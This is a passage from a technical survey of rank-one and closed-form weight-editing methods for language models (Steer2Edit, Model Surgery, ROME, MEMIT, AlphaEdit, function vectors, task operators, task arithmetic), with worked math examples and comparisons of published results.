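where $u$ is the steering direction for that layer and type of module. The row $k_i$ is the input direction to which the component's output along $u$ is most sensitive. Substituting it into the edit gives a multiple of $uu^\top W_i$, which is the amplification formula from above with a separate strength for every component.

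The strength depends on how well the component's average output already lines up with $u$:

$$g_i = \cos(u, W_i\mu_i), \qquad \lambda_i = \operatorname{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{\max(\lvert g_i \rvert - \rho a,\ 0)}{\rho(1 - a)}.$$

The edit strengthens components that write along $u$, weakens those that write against it, and leaves those with $\lvert g_i \rvert$ below the threshold $\rho a$ unchanged. The setting $\rho$, which has separate values for attention and MLPs, limits the overall size of the edit, and $a$ controls how many components change. These formulas solve an optimisation problem that rewards alignment with $u$ and penalises large or widespread edits. The method needs no training, but someone has to search for good settings.

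If we treat the whole of $W$ in the small example as one component, then $k = (0, 1)$. The average output is $(2, -1)$, which points partly against $u$, so $g = -0.45$. With $\rho = a = 0.5$, the strength is $\lambda = -0.79$, and the edit changes the average output to $(2, -0.21)$ by weakening the part that opposed the trait. The edit doesn't change the output for the input $(1, 0)$, because that output has no component along $u$. The TFTV edit would add $(0, 2)$.

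In the paper's own tests, the method raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusal rate from 49.9% to 88.2% under two kinds of jailbreak attack (prompts built to get around a model's refusals). Average accuracy on mathematics, programming and common-sense questions fell from 35.5% to 28.0%. Refusals of harmless but risky-sounding requests rose from 60.1% to 66.4%. Steering did worse on both kinds of prompt, with the model refusing 76.0% of the harmless requests and only 80.1% of the attacks. On the 70-billion-weight version of the model, refusals under attack reached 97.0%, but average accuracy fell from 51.8% to 35.7%.

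The edits also suggest where in the model a behaviour is located. The edits for refusal and truthfulness mainly changed a few attention heads, while shortening a model's reasoning required changes to many MLP neurons across the layers.

The choice of row matters mostly for side effects. When *Steer2Edit* replaced $k_i$ with the average input $\mu_i$, the average effect on the target behaviours barely changed (from 0.79 to 0.76 on a scale up to 1), but accuracy on other tasks fell from 0.54 to 0.41. A row along $\mu$ is the obvious alternative to the TFTV row because, for an edit of a given size, it pushes the average input the most (3.16 instead of 3 in the small example). The *Steer2Edit* result suggests that such a row would also affect many unrelated inputs, but Perin and colleagues don't test this.

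An appendix plots Steer2Edit's results against those of full finetuning and rank-1 LoRA. Steer2Edit had a better trade-off than either between changing the target behaviour and preserving other performance. Full finetuning made the models refuse more often, but they also refused harmless requests and lost accuracy, especially Mistral-7B. It made answers modestly more truthful, with some loss elsewhere, and shortened reasoning about as well as steering did. Rank-1 LoRA had almost no effect on any of the three behaviours.

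This is weak evidence that the edit beats finetuning. The finetuned models saw only half of the steering data, and the appendix mentions no search over their learning rates, whereas Steer2Edit's settings were chosen with a two-stage search. Thinking Machines found rank-one LoRA sufficient in reinforcement learning, so a LoRA that barely changes the model after training on refusal examples may have had too low a learning rate.

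### Two evaluations that disagree

*Steer2Edit* reports a better trade-off than steering on all three behaviours. In the tests by Perin and colleagues, the same method often produced a stronger trait than steering, but it always cost more MMLU. The two evaluations differ in almost every respect:

| | *Steer2Edit* | Perin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviours | Refusal under attack, truthfulness, shorter reasoning | Evil, hallucinating, sycophantic |
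| Models | Six, with two per behaviour | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B |
| Steering baselines | Three methods, one of which steers every layer | One vector at one layer |
| Search for Steer2Edit's settings | 125 coarse settings, then a finer search | 125 coarse settings only |
| Check on side effects | Mathematics, programming, common sense or science | MMLU, GSM8K, coherence |
| Steer2Edit against steering | Stronger effect at equal accuracy | Stronger trait in 4 of 6 cases, lower MMLU in all 6 |

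The missing second search probably hurt Steer2Edit's results. For refusal in Llama-2-7B, the finer search covered attention settings between 0.16 and 0.24. The coarse grid goes from 0.1 to 0.3, so it skips this range. The finer search also leaves out MLP or attention edits when they don't help, whereas every coarse setting allows both.

The worst failure also came from settings that nobody had tuned for the task. To suppress a trait, Perin and colleagues reversed the sign of the settings that had best amplified it, for every method. Reversing Steer2Edit's hallucination edit reduced the Qwen model's GSM8K score to 0.80 and its MMLU score to 24.11, which is about the level of guessing. With the TFTV edit reversed, the scores were 72.63 and 69.73, which does show that TFTV is less sensitive to such a reversal.

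Better tuning may not explain the whole difference. Steer2Edit lowered MMLU by 4.3 to 4.9 points on Llama and 6.4 to 8.4 on Qwen when amplifying traits, and its paper never measured MMLU. Steer2Edit may also be poorly suited to these traits. It mainly strengthens what components already write, and neither unedited model showed any "evil", so there was little to strengthen. This can't be the full explanation, since steering did poorly on "evil" too. Neither paper compares the two methods using equally thorough searches on the same behaviours, so the TFTV edit's lead over Steer2Edit is still uncertain.

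### Model Surgery

The edits so far change what a module writes to the stream. *Model Surgery* (2024) instead changes which inputs activate MLP neurons. Wang, Yue and colleagues train a linear classifier to recognise toxic text from the model's activations and use its weights $w$ as the toxic direction. Each row of an MLP's gate matrix determines which inputs activate one neuron. They select the 16,384 rows, out of 352,256, that point most strongly against $w$, and add a multiple of $w$ to each. Neurons that normally stay off in toxic contexts then switch on and move the output away from toxicity. The edit to each layer is again rank-one, because every selected row gets the same addition. But no fixed steering vector has the same effect, because a nonlinear function follows the gate.

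On Llama-2-7B, the edit cut toxicity from 51.4% to 5.2% on one test and from 79.1% to 39.9% on another, while average general ability fell from 35.9 to 34.9. DPO, a finetuning method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, reached 8.5% and 68.7% with general ability at 35.6. On the first test, the recovered fraction against DPO is 1.08. LoRA did much worse, at 34.4% and 86.7%, but Wang and colleagues note that its training data included toxic prompts labelled as non-toxic. The choice of matrix mattered a great deal, since the same procedure on the other six matrices in each layer left toxicity on the first test between 26% and 52%.

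## Rewriting facts by solving for new weights

An edit that makes a model blunter should affect nearly every answer, but an edit that corrects a fact should take effect only when the text concerns that fact's subject. So when a rank-one edit corrects a fact, its row, which selects the inputs, matters as much as its column. The best-known fact editors, ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, calculate their weight changes by solving a least-squares problem.

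### An MLP matrix as a memory

A model that has learned where the Space Needle is will complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find where in the network this happens. They ran GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, on prompts for 1,000 facts that it completed correctly. Adding noise to the tokens of the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then kept the noise but restored parts of the original computation. Restoring the residual stream only at layer 15, at the last token of the name, raised the probability by 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token raised it by up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs raised it by only 1.6.

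They therefore proposed that MLPs in the middle layers work as a memory. The input to an MLP's last matrix $W$, at the last token of the subject's name, is a key $k$ that identifies the subject. The output $Wk$ is a value $v$ that contains the model's information about that subject. One matrix stores many such pairs, with $Wk_i \approx v_i$ for each. Editing a fact means changing the value for one key while disturbing the other pairs as little as possible.

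### One fact: ROME

Let the columns of $K$ be the old keys and the columns of $V$ their values. ROME (rank-one model editing) looks for the matrix $\hat W$ that solves

$$\min_{\hat W}\ \lVert \hat W K - V\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*,$$

where $k_*$ is the subject's key and $v_*$ the new value. The derivation assumes that training has already made $W$ the best fit to the old pairs, which means that

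$$W K K^\top = V K^\top.$$

The constraint adds one term to this condition, with a column $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers:

$$\hat W K K^\top = V K^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top.$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes $V$. With $C = KK^\top$, which is proportional to the (uncentred) covariance of the keys, this leaves $(\hat W - W)C = \Lambda k_*^\top$. Solving for $\hat W$ and then choosing $\Lambda$ to satisfy the constraint gives

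$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}.$$

The column is the gap between the new value and the current one, and the row is the key adjusted by $C^{-1}$. The formula needs only $C$, not the full list of old keys, which nobody has. Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 keys recorded on Wikipedia text.

For the simplest case, let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, $k_* = (1, 0)$ and $v_* = (0, 1)$. The current value is $Wk_* = (1, 0)$, so the gap is $(-1, 1)$. The denominator is 1, and

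$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The new matrix maps the key $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, as required. It still maps $(0, 1)$ to $(0, 1)$, so a fact stored under that key is unchanged.

When $C$ is the identity, ROME makes the same change that gradient descent reached in the two-number example at the start. The covariance matters when keys overlap. Suppose the subject's key is $(1, 1)$ and the old keys lie mostly along the second coordinate, so that $C$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 9. Ignoring the covariance would give the row $(0.5, 0.5)$, and the old key $(0, 1)$ would receive half of the change meant for the new fact. Including it gives $(0.9, 0.1)$, which reduces that share to a tenth.

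### Many facts: MEMIT and AlphaEdit

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to thousands of facts at once. Their editor, MEMIT, adds the new pairs to the old ones and finds the best compromise between them:

$$\Delta = R K_1^\top \left(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top\right)^{-1}.$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the new keys, and those of $R$ are the gaps between the new values and the current ones. $C_0$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary text, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$ (typically 15,000) that sets how strongly to protect old knowledge. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME must store the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT may store it only approximately. In the identity example with $C_0 = I$, MEMIT moves the value only halfway, from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.5, 0.5)$. MEMIT also splits the change equally between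 several layers, which it edits in order. In the 6-billion-weight GPT-J, these are layers 3 to 8.

*AlphaEdit* (2024) protects old knowledge more strictly. It finds the directions that the old keys hardly use, namely the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$ with eigenvalues close to zero, where $K_0$ holds the keys to preserve. Together these directions form the null space. A matrix $P$ projects onto it, so $PK_0 \approx 0$, and the edit is

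$$\Delta = R K_1^\top P\left(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I\right)^{-1},$$

where $K_p$ holds the keys of facts edited earlier. If all the old keys lie along $(0, 1)$, then $P$ keeps only the first coordinate. An edit for the key $(1, 1)$ then has a row along $(1, 0)$ and can't change the output for any old key. In a real model, the null space comes from a finite sample of keys, so some of the change leaks through. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points to earlier work showing that this leak accumulates as edits follow one another.

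### The gradient search for the target

All three formulas take a target value as given, and the methods find that value by gradient descent. ROME temporarily replaces the MLP's output at the last token of the subject with an adjustable vector, then changes the vector in up to 20 steps to make the new answer likely after a prompt with various random openings. A second term in the loss keeps the model's continuation of "{subject} is a" close to the original, so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower after an edit. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports that MEMIT takes up to 25 steps per fact and that 10,000 edits to GPT-J take about nine hours. These are grade three methods because only the weight change is in closed form.

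The two stages can also conflict. *MetaKE* (2026) points out that the search for a target does not account for whether the constrained weight change can reach it.

Knowledge Neurons, a method from the same period as ROME, did not search for a target. It used gradients to choose a few MLP neurons, then wrote the new answer's word embedding into their weights. In tests by Meng and colleagues, the edited model preferred the new answer for 28.7% of facts, compared with 22.2% before any edit, so the embedding was a poor target. *MobiEdit* (2025) keeps the search but estimates its gradient from forward passes, much as MeZO does, so it works on phone chips that can't run backpropagation. *DOW-KE* (2026) drops the intermediate target and uses gradients to optimise the weights directly, so it no longer has a closed-form solution. None of these methods calculates a good target from a formula.

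### Near-perfect scores and realistic tests

In early tests on CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the original in 100% of cases after a ROME edit, and in 96.4% when the prompt was paraphrased. The correct answer remained more probable for 75.4% of neighbouring subjects, compared with 78.1% before editing. Finetuning one layer did as well on the edited fact but scored only 40.4% on neighbouring subjects. MEMIT then wrote 10,000 facts into GPT-J with 96.7% success, compared with 69.6% for finetuning.

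These results are now mostly of historical interest. CounterFact's original test counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one, even if the model would have written something else. Many later tests used teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct preceding tokens when scoring each token of the answer, so an early mistake doesn't affect the tokens after it. They also cut off the model's output at the length of the correct answer.

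Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, removed these aids. They let the edited models write until they stopped naturally and had a judge model mark the answers. The questions were ones Llama-2-7B had got wrong in three standard question-answering datasets, and the correct answers were edited in one at a time. Average success across six methods was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier work.

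That average understates how well ROME and MEMIT did, at 58.5% and 55.2%, because it includes two methods that add separate memory modules and scored 1.2% and 21.6%. Simple finetuning scored 61.1%. On Llama-3-8B, finetuning scored lower than both, at 56.0%, compared with 69.1% for ROME and 64.9% for MEMIT. For a single fact, ROME therefore works roughly six or seven times out of ten, about as often as the version of finetuning in this test. With 1,000 edits in sequence, average success across the methods fell to about 10%.

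### Carrying an edit to its consequences

If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model should also place it in France and no longer place it in Seattle. Fact editors often fail to make these related changes. Even rewording the question lowered ROME's success on Llama-2-7B from 58.5% to 41.1% in *The Mirage of Model Editing*.

Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME edits a fact in only one direction. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the same fact stated with Seattle as the subject, so changing both takes two edits. This follows from the formula, because a question about Seattle produces Seattle's key, while the row of the edit responds mainly to the Space Needle's key.

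A question about the tower's country does produce the edited key. Whether the model answers "France" presumably depends on how much else the new value conveys, since the search for that value only optimizes the probability of the word "Paris". Sometimes the value does convey more. After a ROME edit moved Liberty Island to Scotland, GPT-2 XL included Loch Lomond in its description of the island's surroundings. The negated question about Danielle Darrieux's mother language tests whether the edit has merely tied a word to a name.

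The large comparisons give little evidence of how often each outcome occurs. *The Mirage of Model Editing* does not test such reasoning, and the main scores in the more recent comparisons cover the fact itself, paraphrases, unrelated facts and general ability. The most direct attempt to solve the problem, *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026), presents each new fact within a story and trains the model on questions that take several steps to answer. When the edits came in five batches, the model's performance on earlier batches declined only modestly. The model also handled the consequences of edits better than the baselines did, with no loss on MMLU.

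### Collapse after many edits

Each edit slightly disturbs everything else in the matrix, and the next edit starts from the disturbed weights. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that GPT-J's recall of facts about neighbouring subjects steadily worsened as the number of MEMIT edits, applied one at a time, rose towards 2,000. The model forgot almost three times as many earlier edits with ROME as with MEMIT.

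The usual tests of editing can miss a collapse in a model's general abilities. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits with each method's published settings. AlphaEdit lowered a 7-billion-weight Qwen model's MMLU score from 62.8% to 27.5%, and a Mistral model scored 24.3% after MEMIT. Guessing would give 25%. Edit success stayed at 100% in both models, and the scores for neighbouring facts looked normal. MEMIT did much less harm to Qwen, which still scored 60.5%. Anand estimated the key statistics from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000, which may have made the closed-form editors somewhat worse.

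LoRA edits could also damage a model. An aggressive setting lowered Mistral's MMLU score to 21.3%, while a gentler one left Qwen's unchanged. But the gentler edits made Qwen worse at answering questions about unedited facts when it was given conflicting documents. Anand supplied three documents for each fact, one correct, one outdated and one deliberately misleading. Qwen's accuracy was 59.2% before editing, 47.1% after the LoRA edits and 45.4% after the MEMIT edits.

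Two papers offer related explanations for the collapse. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) found that repeated edits distort the dominant singular directions of the weight matrices, on which general ability depends. Filtering out the parts of each edit that interfere with those directions helped substantially. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) instead examines the directions in which activations normally vary very little. A small edit in those directions is large compared with the normal signal, and repeated edits can add up.

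### Finetuning as a fact editor

By 2024 there were already signs that specialised editors had beaten finetuning because the finetuning baselines were poor. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) made two small changes to ordinary finetuning and matched or beat those editors on large sets of facts. Yang and colleagues, whose finetuning study had attributed the earlier failures to training on one fact at a time, then ran a larger comparison with 3,000 edits, in which the models wrote their answers freely. The three numbers in each cell below are success on the edited fact, success on paraphrases, and average general ability, which was 57.3 for Llama and 58.5 for Qwen before editing. ZsRE is a set of real facts in question form.

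| Model and dataset | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | Finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ZsRE | 26.2 / 23.3 / 25.7 | 64.5 / 40.6 / 54.7 | 99.0 / 75.8 / 57.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, CounterFact | 71.9 / 48.5 / 19.3 | 94.3 / 39.9 / 54.1 | 99.7 / 33.2 / 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ZsRE | 39.6 / 32.1 / 47.9 | 2.7 / 2.3 / 16.3 | 98.9 / 74.4 / 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CounterFact | 68.4 / 40.9 / 44.0 | 32.2 / 18.1 / 17.5 | 99.7 / 11.8 / 58.5 |

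AlphaEdit worked fairly well on Llama but destroyed Qwen, as it did in Anand's test. *ALOE* (2026) also found that its results varied between model families. Finetuning was far more consistent and also faster, taking 0.3 to 0.5 seconds per edit in these four tests, while the closed-form methods MEMIT and AlphaEdit took 9 to 12 seconds. After 100,000 ZsRE edits to a 72-billion-weight Qwen model, finetuning still had 99.8% success, but only 57.6% on paraphrases, and the model's general ability score fell from 64.8 to 62.5.

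The finetuning changed one matrix in one layer, and the choice of layer didn't follow causal tracing. Yang and colleagues tried training 160 places in Llama-3-8B, and almost all of them stored the facts nearly perfectly. They chose layer 22, far above the early layers that MEMIT and AlphaEdit change. Meng and colleagues may still be right about where the model recalls facts, even though training can evidently store them almost anywhere.

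On CounterFact, though, finetuning handled paraphrases worse than MEMIT on both models. Those paraphrases put irrelevant text before the prompt, and MEMIT and AlphaEdit add random openings during the target search to handle this. Yang and colleagues report that finetuning outperforms both methods when it also uses random openings.

Their tests measured general ability but not the effect on other individual facts, where the damage was more serious. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, repeated the 3,000 CounterFact edits on Llama and found that the finetuned model kept its original answer on only 1.9% of unrelated prompts. With AlphaEdit, the figure was 15.8%, which is also poor. They blame the standard training loss, which keeps raising the new answer's probability after it is already clearly the most likely, and doesn't limit changes in the relative probabilities of the other words. Their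 replacement loss stops raising the new answer's probability once it reaches 85%. It also penalises changes in the relative probabilities of all the other words and in the predictions within the prompt itself.

With this loss, the finetuned Llama kept 44.8% of its unrelated answers, and success on the edits stayed at 99.7%. Success on paraphrases fell from 55.8% to 47.4%. On Qwen, the share of unrelated answers kept rose from 8.1% to 29.5%, and paraphrases improved as well. This is the best result in the comparison, but more than half of the unrelated answers still changed. Jeong and colleagues used teacher forcing for these figures, so the success rates are probably too high. They also found that the earlier finetuning method reduced general ability much more than its inventors had measured, from 62.1 to 41.9 on Llama. The cause of this disagreement isn't clear, but it weakens the claim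 that finetuning leaves general ability intact.

### The editors' reply

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, argue that the closed-form approach is sound and that the usual way of applying it in sequence is at fault. A single batch of 10,000 edits works, while MEMIT and AlphaEdit fail after about 2,000 edits made one by one. Their solution is a sequential update that gives the same weights as one large batch. After some rearrangement, the step for a new pair $(k, v)$ is

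$$A_{\text{new}} = A + \lambda_1 kk^\top, \qquad W_{\text{new}} = W + \lambda_1 (v - Wk)\,k^\top A_{\text{new}}^{-1}.$$

The matrix $A$ starts as the weighted covariance of the old keys, and each edit adds its key to $A$, so the individual pairs don't need to be stored. The original model must stay available because the keys and target values have to come from it. Liu and colleagues prove that the size of the weights then stays below a fixed limit however many edits follow. The corresponding limit rises in proportion to the number of edits for MEMIT, and with the logarithm of that number for methods like AlphaEdit, which take earlier keys into account.

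In an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model, the new version of MEMIT had 98.8% success after 1,000 CounterFact edits and 91.3% after 10,000. Between those points, the model's MMLU score fell from 72.5% to 70.5%. Four methods that instead try to limit the damage by trimming each edit after computing it delayed collapse by only a few hundred edits.

This largely rebuts the claim that closed-form editors must collapse, but not the claim that finetuning is better. After 10,000 edits, success on paraphrases was 49.0%, and the model kept its original output on only 8.8% of unrelated CounterFact prompts. The exact match with batch editing also holds only if each layer has its own fixed targets, but standard MEMIT recomputes the later layers' targets after changing the earlier layers.

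The closed form could still have an advantage when facts arrive one at a time and each must take effect immediately. Yang and colleagues suggest adding each new fact to the accumulated set and finetuning again, or waiting to collect a small batch. At 0.27 seconds per edit, a full run over 3,000 facts takes about 13 minutes, while the closed form's sequential update needs one target search and one matrix calculation per edited layer.

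## Copying a skill from a prompt or from another model

Fact editors use gradients to search for their target because no formula gives it. A target for a skill is often easier to get. If a prompt contains a few examples, such as "hot: cold" and "tall: short", many language models will give the antonym of the next word. This is called in-context learning, and the activations recorded while it happens can serve as the target. Another source is an already finetuned model, whose weights contain the change to copy.

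### Condensing examples into a vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a small number of attention heads carry much of the information about which task the examples show. Their method adds up the outputs of those heads:

1. Write prompts with several example pairs for a task, followed by a new input, and keep the prompts that the model completes correctly.
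2. Average each attention head's output at the last token over these prompts.
3. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that they no longer show the task. Run the model on the shuffled prompts with one head's output replaced by its average from step 2, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Take the set $S$ of heads with the largest rise across all tasks (10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J) and add up their averages for the task $t$:

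$$v_t = \sum_{j \in S} \bar a_j^{\,t}$$

The result is a function vector. Adding it to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way up the network, makes the model do the task without any examples. The procedure uses only forward passes. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extends the procedure from examples to other kinds of task prompts.

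On six simple tasks, a function vector raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% and that of a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model from 8.2% to 83.8%. Todd and colleagues counted only questions the model answered correctly with ten examples in the prompt, so the full prompt would score 100%, and the vectors recovered 55% and 82% of its gain. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. For example, GPT-J completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the antonym 68% of the time.

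In-context task vectors, which Hendel and colleagues introduced in the same year, do not require a search for heads. They are taken directly from the residual stream while the model reads the examples, as *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) explains. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that both kinds of vector tend to work only at the colon before the answer. It also could not get function vectors to work on Gemma 3 models without examples in the prompt.

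### Matching the full prompt

Until recently, researchers compared such vectors only by their accuracy. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose comparing the model's whole set of answer probabilities with those it gives when the examples are in the prompt:

$$d = \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{prompt}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\,P_{\text{vector}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

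$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Computing $d$ requires only questions, not correct answers. In their tests of four older methods, a lower $d$ correlated with higher accuracy, and most of the correlations were stronger than 0.6.

They then designed a method to make $d$ small. Let $h_0$ be the final layer's activation at the last token without examples and $h_{\text{ex}}$ the same activation with them. The method finds the matrix $M$ that minimises

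$$\sum_x \lVert h_{\text{ex}}(x) - h_0(x) - M h_0(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert M\rVert^2$$

and adds $Mh_0$ to the activation. This problem has a closed-form solution, and the inputs are 30 labelled examples for the prompt and 256 unlabelled questions. Unlike a function vector, the addition depends on the question.

On eight text classification tasks, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 63.5% with no examples in the prompt and 82.7% with all 30. The new method reached 75.5%, which is 62% of the gain from the examples, while in-context task vectors recovered 38% and function vectors 17%. The new method took about a tenth as long per answer as the full prompt.

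Kwon and colleagues also trained a LoRA to match the same activations. Their closed-form method was more accurate with 10 examples. The LoRA was more accurate with 30 or 50 but took about three times as long to fit. Because the LoRA was trained to imitate the prompted model and not directly on the labels, the test doesn't show how the closed-form method compares with ordinary finetuning.

Matching the prompt makes sense only if the prompt works well, because a faithful copy also reproduces the prompt's mistakes, and the criterion would penalise a vector that did better than the examples.

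### Tasks where a fixed vector fails

Classification needs one word from a short list. Reversing a list is harder to copy, because every part of the output depends on the details of the input. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, start from an exact description of what examples do to an attention head:

$$u = w\,u' + b$$

Here $u$ is the head's output with the examples in the prompt, and $u'$ is its output when the examples are hidden from it. The weight $w$ is the share of the head's attention on the rest of the prompt, and $b$ is the examples' contribution to $u$. If a head gives the examples 30% of its attention, then $w = 0.7$.

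The method averages $w$ and $b$ over 32 prompts and applies them to every head in later runs without examples. It needs no gradients. Because $w$ multiplies whatever the head is computing at the time, the effect still depends on the input. The table shows accuracy in percent for an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model:

| Task | No examples | In-context task vector | Function vector | Task operator | Eight examples in the prompt |
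|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convert to capital letters | 0.0 | 94.5 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Translation | 0.0 | 49.2 | 36.7 | 67.2 | 68.8 |
| Reverse a sequence | 0.0 | 9.4 | 21.1 | 60.2 | 67.2 |
| Remove duplicates | 0.0 | 9.4 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 76.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 58.8 | 73.7 | 63.6 | 78.6 | 90.8 |

The older vectors were good enough for capital letters but lost most of the prompt's gain on reversal. The zeros in the first column are presumably there because the task isn't named in the prompt, and a one-line instruction might have raised them.

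Part of the improvement comes from applying the operator at more positions. On a smaller Qwen3 model, restricting the operator to the fixed words of the prompt template cut reversal accuracy from 39% to 8%, while translation accuracy stayed at 67%. Both parts of the formula were also necessary, since translation accuracy fell to zero with only $w$ or only $b$ at the template positions.

Xiong and colleagues compared the operator with a method that trains a small language model to produce a vector for each input, but not with ordinary finetuning. The trained method, given 128 examples, beat the operator, given eight, in one of four tests (26.6% against 17.2% on removing duplicates with the smaller model) and lost the other three. The operator also reproduced the prompt's failures. On a hard science test, eight examples in the prompt lowered a small Llama model's score from 26.3% to 24.2%,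 and the operator lowered it to 22.7%.

### Writing a prompt into the weights

A task operator has different values for different token positions, so converting it into a single weight edit loses something. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues, 2025) explains this loss for a whole transformer block. It builds on an earlier proof that a prompt has exactly the same effect on a block as a weight change that is different for every token.

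Let $a$ be the attention output at some token without the instruction, and $a + \delta$ the output with it. The MLP's first matrix $W$ then receives $a$ when it should receive $a + \delta$. The rank-one edit

$$\Delta = \frac{W\delta\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

corrects this, because $(W + \Delta)a = Wa + W\delta = W(a + \delta)$. The attention output also goes around the MLP in the residual stream, where $\delta$ is missing too. Adding $\delta$ to the MLP's last bias puts it back. The block's output is now the same as if it had seen the instruction.

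For example, let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad a = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Then $W\delta = (0, -1)$ and

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The edited matrix turns $a$ into $(1, 0)$, which is also what the original matrix makes of $a + \delta = (1, 1)$.

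Both $a$ and $\delta$ change from token to token. To store an instruction permanently, Mazzawi and colleagues look for the single change that comes closest to all the exact ones. For the bias, that is the average of the $\delta$'s, which is the difference in means between activations with and without the instruction. For the matrix, least squares gives

$$\Delta = \left(\sum_i W\delta_i a_i^\top\right)\left(\sum_i a_i a_i^\top\right)^{-1}.$$

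This is MEMIT's formula with the $a_i$ as keys and the $W\delta_i$ as gaps, but without the term that protects old knowledge.

A single change loses accuracy when tokens need different corrections. Suppose $W$ is the identity matrix and two tokens both have $a = (1, 0)$, but one needs $\delta = (0, 1)$ and the other $(0, 3)$. The best fixed matrix adds $(0, 2)$ for both, which is wrong each time. If there are too few examples for the recorded $a_i$ to cover every direction, many matrices fit them equally well but behave differently on new inputs.

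They applied the method to the 1-billion-weight Gemma 3 model, layer by layer, with 5 or 10 examples for most tasks and no gradients. Scores are percentages:

| Task | Instruction in the prompt | Instruction in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply three digits | 100 | 100 |
| Translate French words | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Translate Spanish words | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0 | 47.6 |
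| Look up one of 32 invented dictionary entries | 100 | 91 |

The perfect arithmetic score is somewhat inflated because it is the best of ten steps, measured on the test questions. Translations are scored on similarity in meaning, so near misses get credit, while a capital has to match exactly. This may explain part of the gap between those tasks. When rewriting toxic comments, the edited model removed toxicity as well as the prompted one (6.2% were still toxic, against 6.7%) but kept less of the original meaning.

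Accuracy fell most, from 91% to 42.7%, when the questions about the 32-entry dictionary were phrased differently from those used to compute the edit. Mazzawi and colleagues attribute this drop to overfitting. They don't compare their edits with finetuning. They also test only the task itself, so it is unclear what else the edits change. Side effects seem likely because the edits lack MEMIT's protective term.

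### Task arithmetic and contrastive weight steering

A finetuned model already has the skill in its weights. Task arithmetic, the 2022 method of Ilharco and colleagues, copies it with one subtraction and one addition:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{finetuned}} - \theta_{\text{original}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\tau$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights of a model and $\alpha$ for the strength. All the gradient steps took place in the earlier finetuning. If $\theta$ is the original model and $\alpha = 1$, the sum is the finetuned model. The method becomes useful when one changes the strength, subtracts the vector, combines several vectors or adds one to a related model. One later example is the 2024 "chat vector", which *DeCoVec* (Li and Wang, 2026) describes as transferring conversational ability to base models.

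A task vector contains everything that finetuning changed, including the effects of incidental features of the training data, such as the length or topic of the examples. This may be why subtracting three task vectors damaged Llama's mathematical ability so much in the tests by Perin and colleagues.

Contrastive weight steering, the two-copy method from those tests, removes some of this baggage by subtracting one finetuned copy from the other:

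$$w = \theta_+ - \theta_-$$

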